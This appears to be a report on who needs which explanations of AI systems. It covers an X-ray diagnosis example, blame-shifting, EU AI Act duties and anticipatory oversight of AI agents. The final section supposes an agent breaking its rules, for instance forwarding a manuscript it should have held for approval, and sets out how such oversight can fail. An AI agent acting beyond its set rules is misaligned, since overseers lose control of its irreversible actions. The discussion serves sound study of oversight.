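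Justifiability is also better suited to allocating kidneys than to diagnosis. A patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, and good moral reasons for using the X-ray tool are not evidence either way. Babic and colleagues in effect accept this, since they say a model should be reliable as well as justifiable. Their proposal is about what Buijsman calls normative justification, so the director still needs evidence for her belief.

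### Roles in which people can explain the decision

Buijsman's 2026 paper proposes changing what the AI does. He argues that opaque systems can lead to worse results even when they are accurate, because people rely on them badly and find their mistakes hard to correct. A person may accept all the facts behind a decision and dispute the reasoning, which is impossible if nobody can state it. He therefore recommends avoiding systems whose output is much the same as the final decision, and gives three examples of better roles:

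- A system for suspected sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them. The clinician makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI.
- In a breast-screening trial, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either of them flags a scan, the patient has further tests.
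- A health insurer's system automatically approves claims with high scores. An employee assesses the rest without AI help and can explain any rejection.

These arrangements avoid Herbert's problem, because nobody has to choose between their own judgement and an unexplained recommendation. The AI still has some influence, though. If the sepsis system never suggests the right disease, the clinician may have a good explanation for a wrong diagnosis. If only the AI flagged a woman's scan, she can't learn why she needs more tests, though she can get an explanation of the eventual diagnosis.

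They can also do harm. Suppose the hospital uses the X-ray tool as an independent second reader for bedside films, and sends a patient for more tests if either the doctor or the tool reports pneumonia. The doctor is right about 80% of patients with pneumonia and 80% of those without it, and her errors are unrelated to the tool's. Together they miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of pneumonia cases, compared with 20% for the doctor alone, but they send 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of patients without pneumonia for more tests, up from 20%.

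Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these difficulties, his argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. Arguments from autonomy and legitimacy would remain, because people should be able to challenge decisions about their lives even when the results are good on average. Under the proposal, the director's belief has to be about how the doctor, the tool and the follow-up tests work together. She needs evidence about this before she authorises the second reader, so a trial that measures only the tool's accuracy would not be enough.

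## When one person has several roles and the purposes conflict

Davidovic's matches are simple to apply when the ward doctor, the manager and the medical director are three people with one purpose each. In a small clinic, one doctor might buy the X-ray tool, use it and answer to patients for its mistakes. Even in a large hospital, the ward doctor has to use the tool safely and defend her decisions afterwards. Other writers' schemes don't start from purpose and would give her different information.

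### Starting from roles, wishes or questions

Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, group people by community into developers, theorists, users and "ethicists", who include policymakers and critics. They propose building each explanation in three layers, so that people can open the ones they need. For a system that labels a wildlife photograph "gorilla", the first layer is a heat map of the photograph. The second names the highlighted parts as features of a gorilla, and the third gives examples showing that the system doesn't mistake people for gorillas. Users mainly need the second and third layers.

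Preece and colleagues' category of users is very broad. For an insurance company that uses AI to price policies, it includes the staff who run the tool, the company's director and the clients. In a hospital, the ward doctor, the medical director and the patient would likewise all belong to one community, although they make different decisions.

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) collected people's wishes for AI systems from more than 100 publications and assigned them to users, developers, affected parties, regulators and "deployers", such as a hospital manager who adopts a diagnostic system. Most of those publications claimed that explanations would satisfy the wishes but didn't test this. Langer and colleagues also distinguish between whether a system is fair or safe and whether a person can tell that it is. Explanations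 mostly help people tell. A doctor who learns about the bedside films can tell that the tool is unreliable on them, but this doesn't make the tool read them any better.

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, starts from the question a person is asking and what they want to change. He distinguishes four types of explanation:

- A *diagnostic* explanation identifies what inside the model contributed to one output.
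- An *expectation* explanation describes how the model generally behaves.
- An *explication* makes an output understandable to a particular person.
- A *role* explanation concerns whether the model should be doing this job at all.

He compares these to questions about a wrong prescription. Someone would examine the doctor's judgement and her diagnostic tests to find out why it was wrong, and check whether she was a qualified doctor to find out if she should have been prescribing.

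Suppose the X-ray tool reports no pneumonia on a bedside film, and the ward doctor has to decide whether to believe it. The four schemes would recommend roughly the following:

| Scheme | Starting point | What the ward doctor would get |
|---|---|---|
| Davidovic | Her purpose, which is safety | A warning that the tool does badly on bedside films |
| Preece and colleagues | Her community, which is users | The parts of the film behind the finding, named in medical terms, with examples of mistakes the tool avoids |
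| Langer and colleagues | Her wishes, such as knowing how far to trust the tool | Whatever helps doctors like her to judge this, which someone has to establish by testing |
| Yao | Her question, which is how far to trust the tool | An understandable account of the finding, and evidence of how robust the tool is |

The experiments support using the warning for this decision. Naming the highlighted parts of a film might make a heat map easier to read, but the doctor would still have to work out whether the tool had used them correctly. Yao's evidence of robustness could include the warning, so his scheme and Davidovic's partly agree.

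What to explain depends on a person's job and existing knowledge as well as their purpose. The ward doctor and the manager both want safety, but Davidovic gives them different information because they do different jobs. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that it was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. Gilpin and colleagues would also consider what each person already knows. A radiologist can use an explanation about visual features, but another doctor would need someone to interpret it.

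It therefore seems better to match explanations to the decision a person has to make. Her role determines which decisions are hers, her purpose determines what counts as a good decision, and what she already knows determines what she still needs to learn.

### A user who also has to answer

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that clinicians who use AI may be legally and morally accountable for acting on its predictions. They add that one person may want explanations for several purposes, such as checking that a model complies with regulations and deciding whether to trust a single prediction.

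Suppose the ward doctor suspects pneumonia on a standing film, but the tool reports none. She knows only that she should distrust the tool on bedside films, so she follows the tool here. The tool is wrong and the patient gets worse. Her decision was likely to be right, because the tool is right in 83% of such disagreements on standing films, but she didn't know that. If the family asks why she set aside her own judgement, she can only reply that nobody had warned her about the tool's results on standing films.

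The short warning was enough for the doctor as a user but too little for her as a responsible person. Putting all the figures on her screen might not help, since Preece and colleagues warn that detailed explanations can overwhelm people. McDermid and colleagues offer a better approach, which is to sort explanations by whether people need them before, during or after a prediction. The hospital could teach the doctor the accuracy figures before she starts, show her the short warning with each bedside film, and keep more detailed records for investigators. She needs the figures before she decides, because if she learns them only after the patient is harmed, they may show that her decision was sound but can't have been her reason for it.

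Investigators may want an explanation of every output, but showing these explanations to doctors could make them accept more wrong answers, as happened with the beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The hospital can store the explanations for investigators to read later without showing them to doctors.

Other conflicts are harder to avoid. Langer and colleagues note that explaining how a personnel selection test works could help applicants game it. They also describe an experiment in which extra information about an automated selection system made it seem more transparent but less acceptable, so a company that wants applicants to accept its system has a reason to tell them less. Lower acceptance isn't always bad, though, because people who understand a poor system should be less willing to accept it.

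### Warnings that shift the blame

A warning also gives the hospital a defence. If the ward doctor follows the tool's reading of a bedside film and the reading is wrong, the manager can point out that the doctor knew the risk. This is fair only if the doctor could have acted on the warning.

Suppose there are 200 bedside films and she has time to read only 40 of them herself. She follows the tool on the other 160, and it misreads 56 of them, whereas she would have misread 32. After the warning she can no longer plead ignorance, but she has no more time than before. The 24 extra errors result from staffing, which the manager controls.

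*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the doctor's position. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation at the expense of the nearest operator. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped water flowing through part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The backup supply didn't work because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no indicator for those valves and no direct reading of the water level, which operators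 had to infer from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

Early news reports mainly blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that blaming them drew attention away from people who had more control over the operators' working conditions. The control room's designers had given operators misleading information, managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters and cut corners on testing the valves, and regulators had neglected valve maintenance.

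Unlike the operators, the ward doctor has the information, but she has no time to use it. A hospital that applied only Davidovic's first match could put her in this position, because a warning is easy to add and makes her look as if she is in control. Before blaming her, the hospital should ask whether she could recognise the film, had time to read it or someone to consult, and was free to overrule the tool. If so, and she still ignored the warning, holding her responsible does not make her a scapegoat.

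Explanations can also shift blame onto the people a system makes decisions about, as Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that more collateral would have got her the loan, she appears to have had control over the outcome, even if she had no way to obtain more. A system that gives reasons may also look like an agent that deserves blame. In both cases, people may pay less attention to the developer. Lima and colleagues add that users can get blame that belongs to developers, because users are closer to the harm.

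They support this with research showing that people blame AI systems for harmful decisions, and blame agents more when their actions seem intentional. But they don't report an experiment in which adding an explanation shifted blame from one party to another. The risk is plausible, but they don't establish how large it is.

One remedy is to include people's decisions in the explanation. McDermid and colleagues point out that a feature's importance in a model partly reflects choices made by the people who trained it, and that those people must answer for their choices. Yao compares explanation methods to a flight recorder, which is only the start of a crash investigation. Investigators also look at the pilots, maintenance crews and the rules they worked under. Similarly, an inquiry into a misread film should cover who knew about the tool's 65% accuracy at the bedside and who decided how many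 films each doctor had to read.

### Explanations from an interested party

The person who supplies an explanation may have something to gain from it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative contexts, where everyone wants the system to work well, from adversarial ones, where the parties' interests conflict. A developer looking for faults in her own model wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that has refused someone a loan has an incentive to give an explanation the applicant can't use to challenge the refusal.

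The bank may not have to lie. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to the same model's prediction about the same person and got very different results. One method gave a large weight to the first of the 12 features, while another ranked the ninth as most important. The researchers argue that there is no single true answer to how much each feature contributed to a complicated model's prediction, so the bank can choose the method that suits it.

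It can also choose whom to compare the applicant with. SHAP, for example, measures a person's features against those of a comparison group. If a bank's score is a simple sum, each feature contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. Suppose the bank gives one point for every €1,000 of income and takes off 20 for each missed payment. An applicant who earns €30,000 and has missed one payment scores 10.

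| Comparison group | Average income | Average missed payments | Average score | Contribution of her income | Contribution of her missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | €40,000 | 1 | 20 | −10 | 0 |
| Applicants of her age | €30,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | −10 |

She scores 10 points below average in both groups. Her low income accounts for the whole gap in the first comparison, and her missed payment accounts for all of it in the second. Both calculations are correct, but a bank that wanted the refusal to look like her fault would choose the second.

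Bordt and colleagues regard medical diagnosis as partly cooperative, since a manufacturer and the doctors who use its product both want correct diagnoses. But if a patient's family seeks compensation for a misread film, the manufacturer has a reason to favour whichever explanation makes the tool seem least at fault. A heat map may therefore be acceptable evidence for assessing safety but poor evidence for deciding who is responsible.

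A manufacturer can also be selective with information about the whole system, for instance by advertising the tool's overall accuracy of 89% and leaving out the 65%. However, the hospital can check those figures by running the tool on its own films, whereas it has no comparable way to find out which of two valid attributions is right. Bordt and colleagues also think testing a system's decisions directly is usually better than testing explanations of them.

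### Wood's doubts about explaining military AI

The philosopher Nathan Wood questions whether people who deploy AI systems have much use for explanations at all. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he responds to bodies such as the International Committee of the Red Cross and the United States Department of Defense, which treat explainability as relevant to AI-enabled weapons. He argues as follows:

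1. Many autonomous military systems contain no AI, so explainable AI is irrelevant to them.
2. Most of those that do contain AI use fairly simple kinds, which are easy to explain.
3. For the systems that really are opaque, explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters. They are much less relevant to the people who deploy the systems.
4. Responsible use depends far more on human–machine teaming, meaning how well people and systems work together.
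5. Explanations may make teaming worse, because people may assume that an explainable system is less likely to make mistakes.

Wood concludes that armed forces should not overestimate explainability, but he doesn't want them to abandon it.

The third step is plausible because designers can change a system and operators usually can't. If a designer learns that a model recognises military vehicles by their background, she can retrain it on different images. An operator with a few seconds to act can accept the output, reject it or switch the system off, so she mainly needs to know whether the output is likely to be wrong.

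McDermid and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict when intensive-care patients are ready to come off a ventilator. The networks were about equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%, but feature attribution showed that the first relied more on signs that clinicians would consider, and hardly at all on age or gender. McDermid and colleagues caution that ignoring such characteristics doesn't make a model unbiased. The finding could still help a developer or regulator choose between the networks, but a doctor whose hospital has already installed one no longer has that choice.

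Wood and Davidovic largely agree that end users have little need to know how a system reached an output. Wood's emphasis on teaming is a useful addition, because the traffic-light experiment suggested that people may need practice before they can apply a warning.

They disagree more about overseers. Suppose a commander wants to use a drone in a desert, but its developers trained it on images of woodland. On Davidovic's view, she may need to know about the training data even though she is deploying the drone rather than designing it. Wood could reply that the designers should give her a simple operating limit, such as "not tested in deserts". That would be enough for differences the designers had thought of. But the commander may be the first to learn that aid lorries in this desert look like the enemy's trucks, and only the designers know whether the training images included anything similar.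 The best reply to Wood is that someone has to put these two facts together, although the commander might need only a designer she can ask rather than the data itself.

On responsibility, Wood's view is compatible with Davidovic's requirement of a justified belief, because good test results can be enough to justify that belief. Investigators may need to know much more after an unlawful strike, but their work is similar to that of Wood's troubleshooters.

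His worry about overconfidence has some experimental support. Explanations increased over-reliance in some of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, though they reduced it in the maze experiments. Neither study tested whether commanders become less careful because a weapon is supposed to be explainable. Davidovic's warnings should carry less of this risk because they draw attention to failures, but an incomplete list may still lead people to trust the system too much in the cases it omits.

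### Passing information between people

Giving people separate explanations works only if each fact reaches someone who can act on it. At Three Mile Island, the control room had no way of seeing that the test had left the valves closed. In the hospital, information would have to pass between people in both directions:

- The manufacturer tells the manager where the training films came from, how accurate the tool is on each kind of film, and when it changes the tool.
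- The manager tells the doctors which films to distrust and how accurate the tool is on each kind. She also makes sure they have time to read the films they shouldn't leave to the tool.
- The doctors tell the manager about errors and about anything unusual in their patients or equipment.
- The manager tells the medical director the results for each kind of film, and whether the doctors can act on the warnings.
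- The director tells the manager what she is willing to answer for, and restricts the tool if the evidence is too weak.

The doctors' reports matter because each doctor sees few errors. Suppose 20 doctors share the 1,000 films equally, and the tool misreads 30 of the 50 standing films with implants. On average, each doctor would see two or three of these 50 films and one or two of the errors. No doctor could be expected to notice a pattern, but the manager would if the doctors reported every error. They are less likely to report errors if they expect to be blamed for following the tool.

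Someone independent should check the manufacturer's figures, especially if the hospital might later rely on them in a dispute. The director must also be able to put the information together, or the hospital may fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

If one doctor in a clinic is the AI tool's user, overseer and responsible person, information can't get lost between colleagues, but nobody else is there to notice what she has overlooked. She would need someone outside the clinic to review her errors and her reasons for using the tool.

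## What the law requires each person to be told

The information the hospital needs will not reach the right people if the manufacturer withholds its accuracy figures or the manager does not pass them on. The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of this sharing. It is also a good test of Davidovic's proposal, because its drafters had to specify who receives which information.

The Act places most of its duties on organisations. A *provider* develops a system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer* uses it. If the hospital is in the EU, the manufacturer of the X-ray tool is its provider and the hospital is its deployer. The duties discussed here concern *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as judging loan or job applicants. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that other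 EU safety laws cover and that need an outside assessment. The X-ray tool would probably fall into this second group as a medical device.

### What the manufacturer must tell the hospital

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider must supply instructions that deployers can understand. Among other things, they must contain:

- the accuracy the deployer can expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it;
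- known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- "when appropriate", its performance on particular groups of people;
- "when appropriate", specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training, validation and test data;
- where applicable, information that helps the deployer interpret the outputs, and a description of any features that help explain them.

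These duties are close to Davidovic's first two matches. The duty to disclose failure conditions is firm, while the duty to describe the training data applies only where appropriate. Davidovic was also more definite about failure conditions than about training data.

The instructions could still leave out figures that the hospital needs. The manufacturer must disclose that bedside films lower the tool's accuracy, but Article 13 doesn't clearly require a separate accuracy figure for them. Writing "accuracy may be lower on bedside films" might satisfy it. The ward doctor would then know when to be careful, but not whether she reads these films better than the tool. The manager couldn't forecast the tool's accuracy at the second hospital.

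The wording on data has a similar weakness. It requires input specifications *or* other relevant information, so a manufacturer might describe the films the tool accepts but not the films used to train it. The manufacturer also can't disclose that the tool misreads films with implants if nobody has noticed the problem.

### What overseers must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the provider must enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

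- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's outputs;
- interpret its outputs correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or override its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The manager and the ward doctor each have some of these abilities. The manager is better placed to monitor the tool across many patients, but only the doctor can set aside its reading of the film in front of her. The Act therefore doesn't separate end users from overseers as Davidovic does, and a hospital could assign oversight to either or both.

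Article 14 also requires more than Davidovic thinks a safety-minded user needs. Its item on automation bias addresses the problem Dell'Acqua found among recruiters, although his study didn't test whether warning them would have helped. Interpreting outputs correctly could require explanations of them, but heat map explanations did not protect hospital clinicians from biased models in the trial.

The stated aim of human oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That aim doesn't include ensuring that there is someone to blame, so by Davidovic's reasoning, Article 14 shouldn't be expected to give a responsible person the knowledge they need.

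Even when a provider makes a tool understandable, a doctor may never learn to use it properly. Article 26 partly addresses this by giving the deployer duties too. According to the guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, the article's second paragraph covers overseers' competence, training, authority and support. The doctor with 200 bedside films and time to read only 40 may have the first three, but whether "support" includes enough time is open to interpretation. If it doesn't, the hospital could obey the law and still leave her to take the blame for errors she had no time to prevent.

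Staff who have no oversight role get weaker protection. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and softened the duty on *AI literacy*, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

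### What the people affected can ask for

Under Article 86, a person has a right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems (RGPD, *Article 86*). The deployer must explain what role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision.

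A rejected job applicant such as April could therefore ask Herbert's company for an explanation. If the X-ray tool missed a patient's pneumonia, the patient's family probably couldn't use this right, because the tool is classified as high-risk as a medical device, not under Annex III. They would have to rely on other law, such as national rules on patients' rights.

*Article 86* also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what that information must contain.

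A mobile phone company refused to give a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it disclosed didn't explain the refusal, since it suggested that her credit was very good. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose CK's data, its formula, the value it gave each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year.

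People have a right to contest an automated decision, and the Court of Justice reasoned that they can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The agency therefore had to explain to CK, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The explanation had to make clear which of her data the agency had used. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in those data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation).

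This applies Davidovic's method of starting from the purpose to someone outside her three matches. The words "actually applied" also matter. Babic and colleagues would accept good reasons for a decision in place of the ones the system used, but a good reason for refusing CK might have played no part in her score.

Counterfactuals give the agency some choice in what it discloses. Suppose the bank that scores applicants on income and missed payments lends to anyone with at least 20 points. The applicant who scored 10 would have got the loan with either €10,000 more income or no missed payment. If the bank mentions only her income, its explanation is true, but she might never learn that the missed payment mattered, or that the bank had recorded it by mistake. A fair explanation under the judgment should cover both her income and the missed payment.

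Companies can't refuse to explain simply by claiming a trade secret. They must give the protected information to the competent authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that national law can't impose a blanket rule denying access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. Review by an authority or court partly answers Bordt and colleagues' worry about explanations from an interested party, because someone independent may then see more than the company chose to disclose.

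It is less certain that a person could use Article 86 to challenge a decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But the Court relied on the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions, and Article 86 doesn't create such a right. AlgoSoc published an argument that Article 86's right to an explanation may have limited practical effect because it is overshadowed by the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. It could still help people when a human made the decision with AI advice, since the GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing.

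### When the duties apply

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and left the wording of all four articles unchanged, but it postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to products such as the X-ray tool from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed these articles because technical standards were late and national authorities were not yet in place.

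Some systems may be exempt for longer. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The manager may therefore buy an X-ray tool in 2029 without the instructions Article 13 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change in design, but the manager would need new tests of the retrained tool either way.

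The amending law also allows the Commission to limit Articles 13 and 14 for products where other EU safety laws protect people at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. This power does not cover Article 26, so the hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers.

It is harder to work out when the right in Article 86 applies. The European Commission's *Article 86* places it in Chapter IX, whereas the postponed duties are in Chapter III. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date the right would take effect, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) confirms that dates the amendments don't address are unchanged. Formally, therefore, people already have this right.

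A bank could nevertheless argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 yet. The right to an explanation applies to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. The exemption for older systems also covers the organisations that use them. A court may have to decide whether this argument succeeds.

### Whether the Act requires a justified belief

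| Person | Purpose | What the four articles provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user (ward doctor) | Safety | If she has an oversight role, the ability to understand the tool's limits and override it, with training and support | A clear right to the accuracy on each kind of film, and enough time to act on it |
| Overseer (manager) | Anticipating failure at a new site | Known and foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy, and data information when appropriate | A firm right to a description of the training data, and test results from the new site |
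| Responsible person (medical director) | Responsibility | Nothing for her in particular, though the hospital must appoint competent overseers | Any requirement that she have grounds for authorising the tool |
| Affected person | Understanding and challenging a decision | For most Annex III systems, the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | A right that covers the X-ray tool |

None of the four articles requires anyone to have a justified belief that a system is reliable, that its output is correct or that using it is acceptable. The hospital could appoint well-trained doctors as overseers even if the director who authorised the tool had read nothing about it.

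Article 14 has a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. They need grounds for accepting that particular match, beyond the system's general record. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if other law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

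Although the Act doesn't require a belief, it could make ignorance a weaker excuse. Once the manufacturer has warned the hospital about bedside films, a director who authorises the tool without reading the instructions can't easily claim that she had no way of finding out. The Act thus indirectly supports Davidovic's third match by making some of the relevant facts available to the director.

### Making the producer pay without proving fault

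Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the producer's beliefs matter much less. The directive covers products marketed after 9 December 2026, including software such as AI systems. A patient seeking compensation must prove that the X-ray tool was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer knew of the defect or was careless. A manufacturer may therefore have to pay even if it had excellent grounds for believing its tool was safe.

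Knowledge remains relevant to one defence, which countries may restrict. The manufacturer can generally avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer's own beliefs are irrelevant. The defence would probably fail for the tool's errors on bedside films, because a simple test of those films would have revealed them.

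A patient can also use information about the tool as evidence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the patient shows that it is likely. These rules make the tool's opacity less of a disadvantage to the patient and more of one to the manufacturer.

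A warning gives the manufacturer only limited protection. Courts consider a product's instructions when they judge its safety, but a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, according to the directive's recitals. The directive doesn't cover whether the ward doctor or the medical director was at fault. National law usually determines that, and what each of them knew may matter a great deal there.

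### What commanders and operators must understand

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to leave room for the people who command and operate them to apply an appropriate level of their own judgment when using force. The directive doesn't set one level for all weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

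The directive calls for training and doctrine that help operators and commanders understand how a weapon's autonomy functions, and its capabilities and limits, in realistic conditions. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These are mostly facts about the system as a whole, as Davidovic would expect for safety. But the directive expects operators and commanders to understand much the same things, whereas she might tell the commander more about the training data.

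The 2023 version goes further on responsibility than the four articles of the AI Act. It requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. A commander who sent a drone into a desert without asking whether anyone had tested it there would have trouble meeting that standard, even if the mission went well. For autonomous weapons outside certain exempt categories, named senior officials must also verify before deployment that the system has met requirements such as realistic testing and adequate training. They need evidence to do this properly, so the rule comes close to requiring them to have a justified belief that the weapon is fit for use. An official could meet this requirement without an explanation of any single output.

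## What people need to know about AI agents whose actions are not reviewed one by one

Davidovic's three matches suit systems whose outputs a person can accept or reject, as a doctor can with the X-ray tool's reading. An *AI agent* often acts without this review. It receives a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out with tools such as email or a web browser, choosing each step based on the last.

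The main example used by Baum and colleagues, an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, shows why reviewing every action can be impractical. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules or declines meetings and passes some items to her, handling dozens of items an hour. Suppose it handles 40 an hour for eight hours, and she needs 30 seconds to check each one. She adopted the agent to save time, but checking its work would take her 2 hours and 40 minutes a day.

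A leader could check every meeting request her AI agent declines and still miss a problem. In the paper's example, the agent has a good reason for each refusal, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the agent refuses them disproportionately often, and the leader has a duty to supervise them. Suppose 100 people ask for meetings in a week, 20 of them students, and the agent turns down 14 students and 16 others. Each of the 30 refusals looks sound. The leader can see the problem only if she knows that the agent refused 70% of the students and 20% of everyone else.

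### What becomes of the three matches

Users of an AI agent need to know when not to trust it before they decide which tasks to hand over, because they won't review each action. A doctor using an AI tool to read X-rays can apply such a warning as she checks each image. Users of an agent also need to know which of its actions they can undo. For example, they can rebook a meeting it declined, but they can't take back a confidential draft it sent once someone has read it.

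The overseer of an agent has a harder forecast to make than the hospital manager, who could count the bedside films at the second hospital before the tool ran there. An agent's own actions partly determine which cases it meets, because a failed search may lead it to another website and a reply may start a new exchange. Nobody can know the full mix of cases in advance, so reweighting old test results won't give a reliable forecast. The training data may still show which kinds of correspondence the agent has rarely met, but the overseer also needs to know which accounts, files and websites the agent can reach, and what would stop it.

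The responsible person can't form a belief about each of 320 actions a day, and Baum and colleagues would not require her to. If the agent sends a manuscript to the wrong person, they ask whether her rules protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she inspected the agent's work often enough for the risks involved. She therefore needs to believe that the rules are adequate, that the agent follows them, and that somebody will notice soon enough if it doesn't.

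### Rules set in advance

Baum and colleagues call their proposal *anticipatory oversight*. They draw on Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, in which the supervisor of an automated process plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes and learns. Watching every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so more of the supervisor's work has to come before and after it acts:

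1. In the specification phase, she writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values and commitments it should weigh, and the *escalation conditions* under which it must hand a matter back to a person.
2. At runtime, the agent plans and acts within those terms.
3. In the inspection phase, she reads the record of what it did, along with any justifications it produced, and revises the rules for the next round.

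They argue that this is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act.

The written rules can't be a plain list of prohibitions, because one consideration can cancel another. The leader normally lets the agent decline unsolicited media requests, but not if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. Nobody could list every such exception, and Baum and colleagues don't ask for that. Many defaults come from her roles, such as her university's confidentiality requirements and a supervisor's duty to mentor. Inspection then reveals commitments she held but had never written down, as the pattern of refusals would.

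Delegating to an employee is easier than delegating to an AI agent, because the employee has professional training and the manager can ask whether he understands why a rule matters. Baum and colleagues think a manager can't rely on either with an agent, so they want the commitments in writing.

The rules also have to be enforced. Developers can train the agent to respond to them, build limits into how it makes decisions, or restrict it from outside, for example by limiting its network access. Escalation conditions restore case-by-case control where it matters most. If the leader has to approve only unpublished manuscripts before they go out, and there are two a day, she spends one minute a day on checks instead of 160. When an action can't be undone, requiring approval first is worth more than any later inspection.

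### Four ways the oversight can fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures. The correspondence agent could suffer any of them:

- *Specification failure*: the rules are incomplete or unsuitable. The leader never wrote that supervising students takes priority over routine meetings.
- *Translation failure*: the system doesn't convert the rules into a form the agent can use. She writes the exception for collaborators, but the software keeps only "decline media requests".
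- *Compliance failure*: the agent doesn't act on the rules it was meant to follow. It forwards a manuscript that it should have held for approval.
- *Inspection failure*: nobody reads the record against the rules, or the record is unusable.

The person who set the rules must answer for specifying them badly or inspecting carelessly. The provider must answer for errors in translating the rules into the system's behavior, and for a system that breaks them or keeps no usable record. If harm occurs even though everyone did their part, the leader is not to blame, but under strict moral answerability she still owes an account of it.

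In this example one woman is user, overseer and responsible person. A larger group might divide the work. An administrator would use the agent's calendar and drafts every day, an IT manager would enter its rules and control its access, and the research leader would answer for it. To detect each failure, they would need to know different things:

| Failure | Administrator (end user) | IT manager (overseer) | Research leader (responsible person) |
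|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the agent is supposed to prioritise, so that she can report odd results | How often it refuses each kind of person | What her roles require, and whether the rules cover it |
| Translation | Which exceptions the leader asked for | The rules in the form the agent received them | Whether anyone has tested that changing a rule changes the agent's behaviour |
| Compliance | What the agent actually sent or booked | Records from the mail server, and any blocked or unusual actions | How often it breaks the rules, and how seriously |
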